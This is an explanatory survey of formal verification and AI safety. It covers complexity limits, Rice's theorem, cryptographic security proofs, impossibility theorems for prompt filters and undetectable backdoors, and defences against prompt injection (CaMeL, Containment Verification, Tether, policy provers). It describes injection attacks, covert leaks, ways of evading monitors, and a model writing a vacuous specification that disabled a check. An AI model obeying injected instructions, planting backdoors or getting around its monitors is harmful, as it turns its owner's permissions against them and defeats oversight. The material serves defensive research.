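OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026 with an AI-generated algorithm. Lance Fortnow's post on a complexity theory blog, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives its running time as a polynomial multiplied by

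2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes another such algorithm, which an internal Claude model found. Both companies had their refutations checked in Lean, a proof assistant.

The new exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and the big-O constant set to 1, it is about 0.97n for a million variables and does not fall to half of n until there are 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. The running time is still far above any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. Verification also remains NP-complete, because Katz and colleagues proved this without assuming ETH.

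The refutation does affect some more precise bounds. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one, so its maximum over a region is easy to find. A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 300 units has at most about 20 billion regions, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations of its hidden units. In general, checking every region takes roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps for a network with d inputs and ℓ layers, where each layer except the last has up to n ReLU units.

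Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that this simple method is essentially the best possible if ETH holds. The exponent would have to grow in proportion to d for a fixed number of layers, and in proportion to ℓ for a fixed number of inputs. These bounds lost their support when ETH was refuted. A method whose exponent grows with √d, for example, is no longer ruled out, though the refutation does not supply one.

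Froese and colleagues also proved a weaker bound that survives. If FPT ≠ W[1], the exponent cannot stay constant as d grows. Under this assumption, no algorithm can find k points that are all connected to each other (a clique) in a network of n points in F(k)·n^c steps, where F is any computable function and c is a constant that does not depend on k. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], but refuting ETH does not refute FPT ≠ W[1]. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses this assumption to rebuild many lower bounds that once relied on ETH.

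Molter also describes Szeider's proposal to assume directly that a clique problem on a k × k grid is as hard as ETH implied. Froese and colleagues translate cliques into networks whose number of inputs grows in proportion to k, so this assumption would restore the bound for d. But researchers adopted this new assumption because an old one had failed, so it deserves some suspicion.

A third replacement for ETH is the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990 and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) revisit in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The hypothesis allows small savings in the exponent but not a lower power of n, so it permits time 2^(n/log n) but rules out time 2^(n^0.99). Brunner and colleagues show how to transfer this limit to any problem into which 3-SAT can be translated. The repaired translation into networks needs only one ReLU for each variable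 and each clause, so under the Satisfiability Hypothesis no exact verifier can handle every network of size s within 2^(s^0.99) steps.

| What no exact verifier can do | Assumption | Refuted? |
|---|---|---|
| Take polynomial time on every network | P ≠ NP | No |
| Take polynomial time on average once the weights contain noise | No fast randomized method for NP-complete problems | No |
| Keep the exponent constant as the number of inputs grows | FPT ≠ W[1] | No |
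| Let the exponent grow more slowly than the number of inputs | ETH | Yes |
| Let the exponent grow more slowly than the number of layers | ETH | Yes |
| Finish within 2^(s^0.99) steps on every network of size s | Satisfiability Hypothesis | No |

The new algorithms are unlikely to speed up verifiers. Computational Complexity notes that they bring no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Translating the arithmetic of a network's weights into clauses would probably also create too many variables.

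### Rice's theorem and its misuse

Given enough time, a computer can answer all the questions so far. But in 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what programs compute, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof needs no unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

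No program can always determine whether another program will ever print the word DELETE. If a checker could do this, then for any program A, we could write a new program that runs A with its output suppressed and prints DELETE if A finishes. The checker could then determine whether A ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every A.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) uses an argument of this kind to conclude that strict containment of a superintelligent machine is impossible, because no procedure can decide for every program whether running it would harm people. The mathematics is correct, but a guard does not have to decide about every program. It can run only programs that come with a proof that they never print DELETE, and refuse all others. It will then reject some harmless programs but never run a harmful one. Rice's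 theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, and programmers can write software with such a proof in mind.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a single ReLU network, which does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. A verifier can in principle settle any property of the kind Katz and colleagues studied by trying every combination of active and inactive units. An agent that can store files and run indefinitely is much more like a general program. For such agents, the theorem does rule out a universal checker, such as an app store review process that admits every safe agent and rejects every unsafe one.

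Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* for a limit that would apply even to single actions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, but a record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no much shorter program can print it.

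Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and a policy as one string x, and lets P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that a sound proof system T cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. If it could, a short program could search through the proofs in T until it found one for such a statement, then print the x in it. This program would consist of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log n digits to write, so it would be a description of x much shorter than n. That contradicts K(x) > n. The argument adapts one that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

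Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant actions of high complexity. That does not follow, because T cannot prove K(x) > n, but a verifier only has to prove P(x). For example, if a policy requires the last binary digit of the output to be 0, half of all outputs comply, including some of any complexity. This meets Hasan's condition that compliant cases be plentiful, yet a program can certify them all by looking at the last digit. More generally, if a program can check a policy on a single case, a record of that check is a proof. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each action, which would be impossible if compliance were unprovable.

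In any sound proof system, some true statements about everything a program will ever do, of the form "program A never prints DELETE", have no proof. If they all had proofs, a checker could decide whether any given program ever prints DELETE by running it while searching for a proof that it never does. Eventually, either the program would print DELETE or the search would find a proof. Rice's theorem rules out such a checker. This incompleteness result does not rule out proofs about programs designed to be provable.

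### What cryptographers mean by provable security

Hard problems make verification difficult for the defender, but cryptographers use them against the attacker. A cryptographic system is provably secure if breaking it, within a stated attack model, would require solving a problem that cryptographers assume to be hard. They prove this with a reduction, which turns any successful attack into a method for solving the hard problem.

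Alice's message authentication code is an example. In the usual attack model, Eve may choose messages and see the number Alice would attach to each. She wins if she then produces the correct number for a new message. Suppose Alice computes these numbers as 128-bit values with a function F that depends on her secret key. We assume that no efficient program can distinguish F from a function whose outputs were chosen at random.

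If the answers were random, Eve could only guess, and she would be right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Suppose she succeeds against F with probability ε. Anyone could then use her to test whether an unknown function is F or random, by answering her requests with that function and checking whether her forgery is correct. The forgery is correct with probability ε if the function is F, and with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ if it is random. The difference, ε − 2⁻¹²⁸, measures how well the test tells the two apart. If no efficient test can achieve a difference above 2⁻⁸⁰, then ε is at most 2⁻⁸⁰ + 2⁻¹²⁸.

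This is an all-strategies guarantee, so it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided they are efficient and stay within the model. It does not cover an attacker who steals the key. It also does not cover one who records a genuine message and resends it, because only new messages count as forgeries under the model.

A security proof can miss an attack if its model is incomplete, as happened with Wi-Fi. The WPA2 standard begins each connection with a handshake in which the device and the access point agree on a fresh key. In 2005 He, Mitchell and colleagues proved that the handshake keeps this key secret and that both sides agree on it. In 2017, when WPA2 protected most wireless networks, Vanhoef and Piessens broke it by making a device reinstall a key that it was already using. Each installation reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key, because an attacker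 may be able to read messages encrypted with the same key and counter value.

The attack did not contradict the proof, because the key stayed secret throughout. The proof's model did not include when or how often a device starts using the key. Manufacturers changed their software to prevent the counter resets, and in 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger proved the patched protocol secure in a more detailed model that includes the counter.

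### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Reductions can also show that a defence is impossible. Many companies protect a language model with a filter, often a smaller model that reads each prompt and blocks harmful ones. Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work. An adversary can easily produce prompts that lead these models to harmful output, and no filter with substantially less computing time than the model can distinguish those prompts from harmless ones.

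The theorem assumes that some puzzles take a minimum time to solve, however many computers work on them in parallel. The model has enough time to decode a prompt hidden in such a puzzle, but the filter does not. A filter that recognised the harmful prompts would have to solve the puzzles faster than the assumption allows. A second theorem describes a setting in which filtering the model's output is also infeasible.

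The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that any model on the market is one of them. Filters can still be useful, because most attackers are less capable than the one in the proof. The theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, or to a monitor that reads the model's internal states. A company can also restrict which prompts it accepts. For example, if customers can only choose from a menu of twenty requests, an attacker cannot hide a different request in the prompt.

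Buyers cannot rule out this kind of failure by looking at a filter's record against known attacks. They should ask how much computation the filter gets compared with the model, and ask again after each upgrade, because a vendor who improves the model but keeps the old filter widens the gap.

### Backdoors that no efficient audit detects

An attacker may also be the model's supplier. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets whoever planted it control the model's answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two theorems about backdoors. In both, the supplier has a secret key that lets it change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly.

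The first theorem covers every classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. A supplier can deliver a backdoored version, and an auditor who can only submit inputs and see answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. An auditor who could read the weights might notice the backdoor. The second theorem covers that auditor too, but only for certain simple kinds of network. If certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network of these kinds from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data. Both proofs are reductions, which show that a successful audit would break the signatures or solve the hard problem.

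Neither theorem is evidence that any existing model contains a backdoor, and the second has not been extended to large language models. Auditors may well find backdoors planted by a less careful attacker, but a clean audit cannot by itself show that a supplier was honest.

The second theorem also limits certification. A sound verifier can't prove the backdoored networks robust, because they aren't. If an efficient one could prove the honest networks robust, its results would therefore distinguish the two groups, which the theorem rules out. So an efficient, sound verifier can't prove even the honest networks robust. A buyer can avoid this problem by requiring the supplier to train the network to be verifiable. A robustness proof for such a network rules out every backdoor that works by changing the input within the certified radius, whoever trained the network. The buyer can also supervise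 the training, including the source of its random numbers.

Buyers can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Randomized smoothing does this for backdoors triggered by small changes to the input, because its guarantee holds even if the underlying classifier comes from a dishonest supplier. A trigger larger than the certified radius may still work.

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that buyers can go further if they know something about the mathematical form of the correct answers. The idea is easiest to see if inputs and answers are whole numbers that wrap around at some maximum, like hours on a clock, and the correct answers satisfy

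f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b).

Suppose that the model is right on 99% of all inputs, but the supplier has planted a wrong answer at x. The buyer picks a random number r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question on its own is a completely random input, so each answer is wrong at most 1% of the time. The difference is therefore correct for x at least 98% of the time, and the buyer can make an error as unlikely as they want by repeating the procedure and taking the most common result.

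The paper's theorems apply when the function that gives the correct answers is close to linear or polynomial, and to some other functions with similarly strong structure. No known equation relates the label of one street photograph to the labels of others, so the method does not yet help with a car's vision system.

### When an assumption turns out to be false

Alice's guarantee and the theorems about filters and backdoors all depend on certain problems staying hard to solve. Cryptographers have rarely proved that such a problem is hard. Their evidence is mostly that capable people have tried to solve it for years and failed, and AI models can now make many more attempts.

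Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two new attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Checking such results can take as much expertise as finding them. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can confirm the HAWK attack by running it against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovers keys. A modest speed-up such as the one for AES is harder to confirm. A proof in Lean can help, but an expert still has to check that the formal theorem states the intended claim, which is the problem of getting a specification right.

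On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they described the findings as no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

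According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". If a proof relied on one of the affected problems being hard, its reduction is still valid, but the proof no longer shows that the system is secure. A better model and a software update were enough in the Wi-Fi case, but when an assumption is false, users have to replace the system. Attackers may also be able to read encrypted messages they recorded earlier.

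Anthropic and OpenAI write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". By that standard, the post-quantum algorithms have earned less trust than their predecessors because researchers have spent less time attacking them. It would be sensible to test them with the strongest available models before everyone depends on them.

False assumptions can also undermine impossibility results. If someone found a fast way to solve one of the problems behind the second backdoor theorem, the proof would no longer rule out an efficient audit of those networks. The first theorem is more durable because it works with any secure signature scheme, so if one is broken, a supplier can switch to another that is still secure.

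## Enforcing rules on what an agent does

A prompt filter has to classify text by its meaning, which an attacker can hide. An agent's actions are easier to check. For example, when the agent's model tries to send an email, an ordinary program can compare the recipient with a list. Several research groups are trying to prove that such programs enforce their rules whatever the model does.

They do so because of prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions, the user's request and the results of its tools as one long sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which someone embeds instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read while doing another task. For example, if an assistant reads its owner's inbox and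 can send mail, anyone who knows the owner's address can put text in front of the model. If the model obeys that text, a stranger is acting with the owner's permissions. Removing the assistant's access to the inbox or its permission to send would make it safe but leave it of little use.

Developers train models to rank the user's instructions above text that arrives through tools. They also filter incoming text or mark its untrusted parts. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that such defences generally depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee. A verifier cannot provide one either, because nobody can specify the set of all texts that contain an injected instruction. Tests can show that a model resists 99% of a given set of injections, but if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 emails has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

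### Treating the model as the adversary

The alternative is to treat everything the model outputs as if an attacker had written it. A component called a reference monitor then checks each action and blocks those that break a policy. The reference monitor dates from a 1972 report by James Anderson for the US Air Force. Every action must pass through the monitor, the monitored program must be unable to alter it, and the monitor must be small enough to analyse completely.

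*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversarial model that knows the rules and the checking program in full, and proves by induction that the model cannot break the rules. The system starts in a state that satisfies them, and the monitor rejects any action that would lead to a state that doesn't, so every state the system can reach satisfies the rules.

The state has to include enough history to check the rule. Suppose an agent may transfer at most €10,000 a day. A monitor that checked each transfer separately would allow any number of €2,000 transfers, while one that stored the day's total would reject the sixth. Wu and colleagues check actions with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. In their money-transfer tests, no attack succeeded, the monitor blocked no legitimate transfer,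 and the core check took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

They present the method as a use of logical paradox and appeal to Gödel's theorems, but the induction needs neither, because a forbidden action fails a check. The assumptions matter more. The agent must be able to affect the world only through the monitor, and the monitor's record of the state must match reality.

### Rules about one run and rules about several

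In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a single run as it unfolds can enforce only rules of the form "this bad event never happens". To state this exactly, let P be the set of runs that a rule permits. The rule has the required form if

every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.

The monitor must step in when that beginning ends. Logicians call such rules safety properties, even if they have nothing to do with accidents.

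The email assistant's rule "never write to an address outside the company" has this form. A run breaks the rule at the moment a message leaves for an outside address, so the monitor can hold each message and check it first. "Every customer eventually gets a reply" doesn't have this form, because a reply could still come no matter how long a customer has waited. With a two-day deadline, a run would break the rule at a definite moment, but a monitor that can only block actions still couldn't enforce it, because it can't write the reply.

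Secrecy is harder for a different reason, which Michael Clarkson and Schneider analysed in 2010. Suppose the assistant can read a file with Bob's salary, and Eve writes to it from outside. It answers "Thanks, received" if the salary is above €50,000 and otherwise stays silent. No message contains the salary, yet Eve learns something about it. To keep the salary secret, the assistant must meet a condition on pairs of runs:

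if two runs differ only in the secret, Eve receives the same messages in both.

No rule about single runs can express the requirement that an assistant's replies to Eve not reveal the salary. An assistant that always thanks Eve keeps the secret, and so does one that never answers her. A rule that accepts both must permit thanks and silence whether the salary is high or low. It therefore also permits an assistant that leaks the salary by thanking Eve at one salary level and staying silent at the other. The requirement is a condition on sets of runs, which Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty.

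A monitor can still protect the salary by enforcing a stricter rule that forbids the assistant from sending Eve anything after it has read the file. Every message she receives was then sent before the assistant read the salary, so the message cannot depend on the salary. But the rule also blocks harmless messages, such as an answer about a meeting time. *Information-flow control* tries to make such rules less restrictive by labeling data and tracking the labels as the data moves.

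### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies information-flow control to agents. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models, only one of which can trigger actions. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Dana a summary of today's meeting notes.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised, and emails the summary to Dana.
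2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter keeps a label on every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the restrictions on the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If Dana may not read everything that went into the summary, the email does not go out.

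Suppose an attacker has added an instruction to the notes telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox. The quarantined model may well follow this instruction, but it can only return text, and the program contains no step that forwards an inbox. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes but can't add new ones, a property Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. This is an all-strategies guarantee because it holds for every text an attacker could plant, and it doesn't assume that either model behaves well.

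Separation alone does not protect the data that flows through the plan. If the user had asked the assistant to write to "the address given in the notes", an attacker who edited the notes could choose the recipient without changing the plan. The labels and policies are meant to handle such cases. An attacker can also make the summary false, and checking the recipient would not catch that.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

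Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted prompt injections. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

With other models, agents have remained well protected but completed fewer tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) adds newly generated injections to AgentDojo's fixed ones and tests CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT. In five of these tests, each with a different model, agents completed between 26% and 60% of the tasks when not under attack, and injections of either kind succeeded less than 3% of the time. One likely reason for the low completion rates is that the planning model has to write a correct program for documents it cannot see.

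*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With them off, some injections succeeded, including two on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The planning model had written a program that would carry out any instructions in the file, which is what CaMeL is designed to prevent.

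That task is hard for any defence because the user has explicitly told the agent to follow a document. The original CaMeL evaluation also recorded two successful injections. In one, the agent made a payment that a document had directed, which CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring rule counted the quotation as an attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that the same few cases remained in four independent systems and attributes them to a general limit of information-flow defences. A flaw in the benchmark seems to explain the hotel review case equally well.

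Among the successors, *The LLMbda Calculus* highlights RANDORI, which it says achieves near-perfect security without any loss of completed tasks. If other groups confirm this on harder tasks, the large loss of completed tasks under CaMeL's policies would seem to come from CaMeL's design rather than from information-flow control in general.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more basic problem when agents work together. In many products, a coordinating agent hands subtasks to other agents, and each agent treats its caller as its user. A value that the coordinator correctly handles as untrusted can be included in its request to the next agent, whose planning model then treats it as a trusted instruction. The system as a whole then fails to provide the guarantee that each agent satisfies individually.

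Multi-CaMeL addresses this gap by sending trusted instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels and passing the labels along. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The improvement over separate CaMeL agents is tiny on this benchmark, but an attacker who knows about the gap would target it every time. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

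### Containment Verification

CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter being correct. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove that comparable software is correct, namely the framework that receives a model's requests and carries them out. Their example is PocketFlow, a small open framework for building agents. They verified it with Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs about the code.

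The proof treats the model as a procedure without a body that may return any action, a technique verification engineers call *havoc*. The framework defines the possible actions in advance as a type, and PocketFlow's type has four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on a list, and take a limited number of steps.

Moon and Varshney describe the framework at two levels. An abstract model states what the framework should do, and is short enough for a person to check. A concrete model follows the actual code. The theorem has two premises:

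- Every step of the abstract model complies with the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI returns.
- The concrete model *refines* the abstract one. Their starting states match, and whenever two matching states receive the same action, each step the concrete model can take corresponds to a step of the abstract model that leads to matching states again. If the abstract step complies with the policy, so does the concrete one.

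Every step of the concrete model therefore complies with the policy, for every possible AI. For any sequence of actions, the starting states match, so the concrete model's first step has a compliant counterpart and is compliant itself. That step also leads to matching states, so the same argument applies to the second step and every later one. Because this holds for any sequence, including one chosen by an attacker, the guarantee does not depend on the AI's capability or alignment.

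The theorem concerns events in the framework's model. To apply it to the real world, Moon and Varshney require *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every external effect available to the agent passes through the checked interface. If the agent can also reach the network directly, or exploit a bug in the operating system, the theorem remains true but does not cover what happens. Their claim that a more capable AI cannot defeat the verified layer therefore holds only at the interface. A more capable AI may be better at finding a way around it, and developers have sometimes left one open by misconfiguring an agent's isolation. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from such gaps. Proofs about the operating system itself could shrink the trusted base further.

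Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney ran their system four times on two agent programs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each proof in under three seconds. To keep a model from writing a specification that merely restates the code, they had it derive the safety property without access to the code. They also rejected any specification that could still be verified after they removed the contents of its proof or inserted an error into the proof.

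These precautions did not catch everything. When the property template had no field for an agent's main action, a model that could read the code left the nearest field empty. The resulting rule in effect required only that every item on an empty list be permitted, which is always true, so Dafny accepted it and nothing monitored the action. Moon and Varshney report this failure and propose also checking that each list a rule refers to can contain something.

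### Agents that run arbitrary commands

This kind of proof is strong when the interface is narrow. If the permitted actions include "run any command", the proof guarantees almost nothing, but programming agents need that action. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by observing what a command does before letting it take effect. It runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, while a proxy holds outgoing network traffic. From these records, it infers a sequence of simpler actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and checks them against a policy. Tether makes the changes real if the policy permits every action and discards them otherwise.

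Suppose a company lets its agent upload a status report to an outside website but wants to keep its inventory private. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and uploads the report again. The two uploads use the same command, so a monitor without memory has to allow both or neither. Tether keeps a confidentiality label σ(f) for each file f, on a scale from public through internal and sensitive to secret. It also keeps a label T for the most confidential material the agent has read. It permits an upload of f to an outside site only if

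max(T, σ(f)) = public.

The copy changes the report's label to sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload. The label would also follow the inventory through any number of intermediate files.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean and proved seven properties of it for action sequences of any length. One is that an agent that has not read secret data will never read any. Only reading a file or receiving network data can raise T, and the policy denies both when the data is labeled secret. So if T starts at sensitive or below, every permitted action keeps it at sensitive or below. It is harder to show that secret data keeps its label through every permitted copy. Other properties limit where confidential data can go and protect system files.

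The proofs cover only the simplified actions, so the translation from system calls is part of the trusted base. No program can always work out from system calls which data went where, so Tether cautiously assumes that data moved between two files whenever a program reads one and then writes the other. When Sistla and colleagues had an AI agent attack the system, 40% of attacks succeeded against the first version. None succeeded against the third, after they had fixed gaps in the tracing that the Lean proofs could not have revealed.

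On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks it was designed to cover and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Auto Mode, a monitor for Claude Code that uses a language model, missed 29 of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of harmless runs. With Tether's policy added to its instructions, it missed 37 attacks but stopped 3.5% of harmless runs. Auto Mode also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

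The comparison favours Tether because it leaves out runs with actions that Tether cannot model, and because Sistla and colleagues had refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. A new set of tasks would be a fairer test. Even a 4.7% error rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, Tether would stop roughly 470 harmless runs for each attack. Of the 74 errors, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, which some users might want to review anyway.

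### Proving what a policy permits

Someone has to write the policy, and increasingly that is an AI. A policy prover checks the policy itself before anyone enforces it. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a system for running agents in sandboxes, includes one. An operator first sets an outer boundary on what agents may ever do. When someone proposes a new policy, the prover searches for

an action a such that the new policy permits a and the boundary forbids a.

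If no such action exists, the new policy stays within the boundary. Otherwise the prover returns an action that exceeds it, just as a network verifier returns a counterexample. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes how NVIDIA encodes whole policies as logical formulas for Z3, a widely used SMT solver.

Other companies have built similar tools. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a prover, also based on Z3, for rules written in its Common Expression Language. Google is concerned that an AI agent may write a policy that passes every existing test but fails on requests nobody tested. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a tool that compares two sets of rules in the policy language Cedar and determines, for example, whether they permit exactly the same requests. AWS says the tool raises no false alarms, so any difference it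 reports is real. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that NVIDIA is adopting Cedar too, partly because a program can always decide such comparisons.

According to Sistla and colleagues, the provers for OpenShell and Cedar analyze one action at a time. If the boundary allows the email assistant to read the salary file and to write to Eve, a policy that permits both actions passes the check, even though together they can leak the salary. Tether's proofs cover such sequences, but Tether adds overhead while the agent is working, whereas the provers run before the agent starts.

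| | Tether | NVIDIA's policy prover |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Seven properties of one policy, for action sequences of any length | No single permitted action exceeds the operator's boundary |
| What it trusts | The translation of system calls into actions, the operating system, Lean | The model of permissions, the solver, OpenShell's enforcement |
| Overhead | Tracing every command, which slowed the experiments significantly | A check for each proposed policy; none for each action |
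| Tasks lost | 4.7% of harmless runs | None from the proof; the operator's policy decides |

An operator could combine the two tools, using a prover to keep routine permissions narrow and Tether's slower tracking where confidential data is involved. OpenShell still has to enforce its policy, which it does outside the agent's process. A supervisor checks outgoing requests and can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords, so the agent never holds them.

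### Harm that obeys the rules

All of these systems enforce the policy they receive, and good policies take a long time to write. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a set of access controls for Linux, took about five years to develop. Their own benchmark policy has 24 rules, plus exceptions for particular tasks. If a task requires writing to a protected folder, the operator has to allow writes to that folder, and an injected instruction can then write there too. Proving a property such as "secret data never leaves" helps, because a person can check one sentence more easily than 24 rules. But the proof still depends on someone labelling the right files as secret.

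An agent can also do harm using only actions that it needs for its work. A programming agent must be able to edit code, and Tether can't distinguish a damaging edit to a permitted file from a useful one. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other can only be judged by their content, which no formal monitor of this kind can do. They suggest adding a language model to classify such edits. The guarantee would then depend on the judgement of a model that an attacker could try to deceive.

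Truthfulness cannot be enforced this way, for the same reason. An email that misstates a company's debts can have the same sender, recipient and attachments as an accurate one, so no rule about those fields can distinguish them. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their theorem because both depend on what the words mean. They propose combining the theorem with statistical bounds on a model's text, such as BEAVER's, which are much weaker for long answers. Manipulation also bypasses effect exclusivity. If the assistant persuades its owner to transfer money, the owner makes the transfer through his own bank account, and no monitor on the assistant receives the request.

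## Proofs written by AI about ordinary software

A monitor that controls an agent depends on ordinary software, such as the operating system it runs on, the library that decodes downloaded pictures, and the code that encrypts messages. A bug in any of these can let an attacker bypass the monitor, however good its policy is. Programmers have known for decades how to prove software free of certain bugs, but doing so was rarely practical. In 2026 language models began writing such proofs on a large scale.

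These proofs cover the software around a model or software that a model has written, but not the model's own behaviour. For example, an assistant could send a secret to the wrong person through a verified messaging app, and every theorem about the app would still be true.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, stating theorems and proving them. Most of the results below use Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). Each has a kernel, a fairly small component that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The rest of the proof assistant, and any AI model working with it, only proposes steps. If a proposed step is wrong, the kernel normally rejects the proof, and only a mistake in the kernel can make a false theorem pass.

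Checking a proof takes no skill, even if finding it took a great deal. For example, finding a factor of 1,000,009 by trying each prime number in turn takes 62 divisions, but multiplying 293 by 3,413 is enough to confirm that the number is not prime. A kernel does the same kind of routine work on proofs of any length. Georges Gonthier's 2005 Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem was a landmark at about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The proof in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) has 13 million lines of Lean, which Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own. To rely on the result, a mathematician only has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, and trust the kernel.

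The kernel confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't tell whether anyone wanted that theorem. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that the program meets this specification:

1. No number in the output is larger than the number after it.
2. Every number in the output also occurs in the input.

Every correct sorting program satisfies both lines, but so does a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, and the kernel will accept a very short proof that it does. If the company also required the output to be as long as the input, a program could still pass by repeating the smallest number, turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The second line should have required each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input, so that only a program that sorts could satisfy both.

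### What proofs used to cost

The usual example of a large software proof is seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system). *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires for every input. Building seL4 took roughly two person-years and verifying it took twenty, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, one person working full time verifies about two lines of code a day. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the length of the proof as 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, needed eight lines of proof for each line of the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

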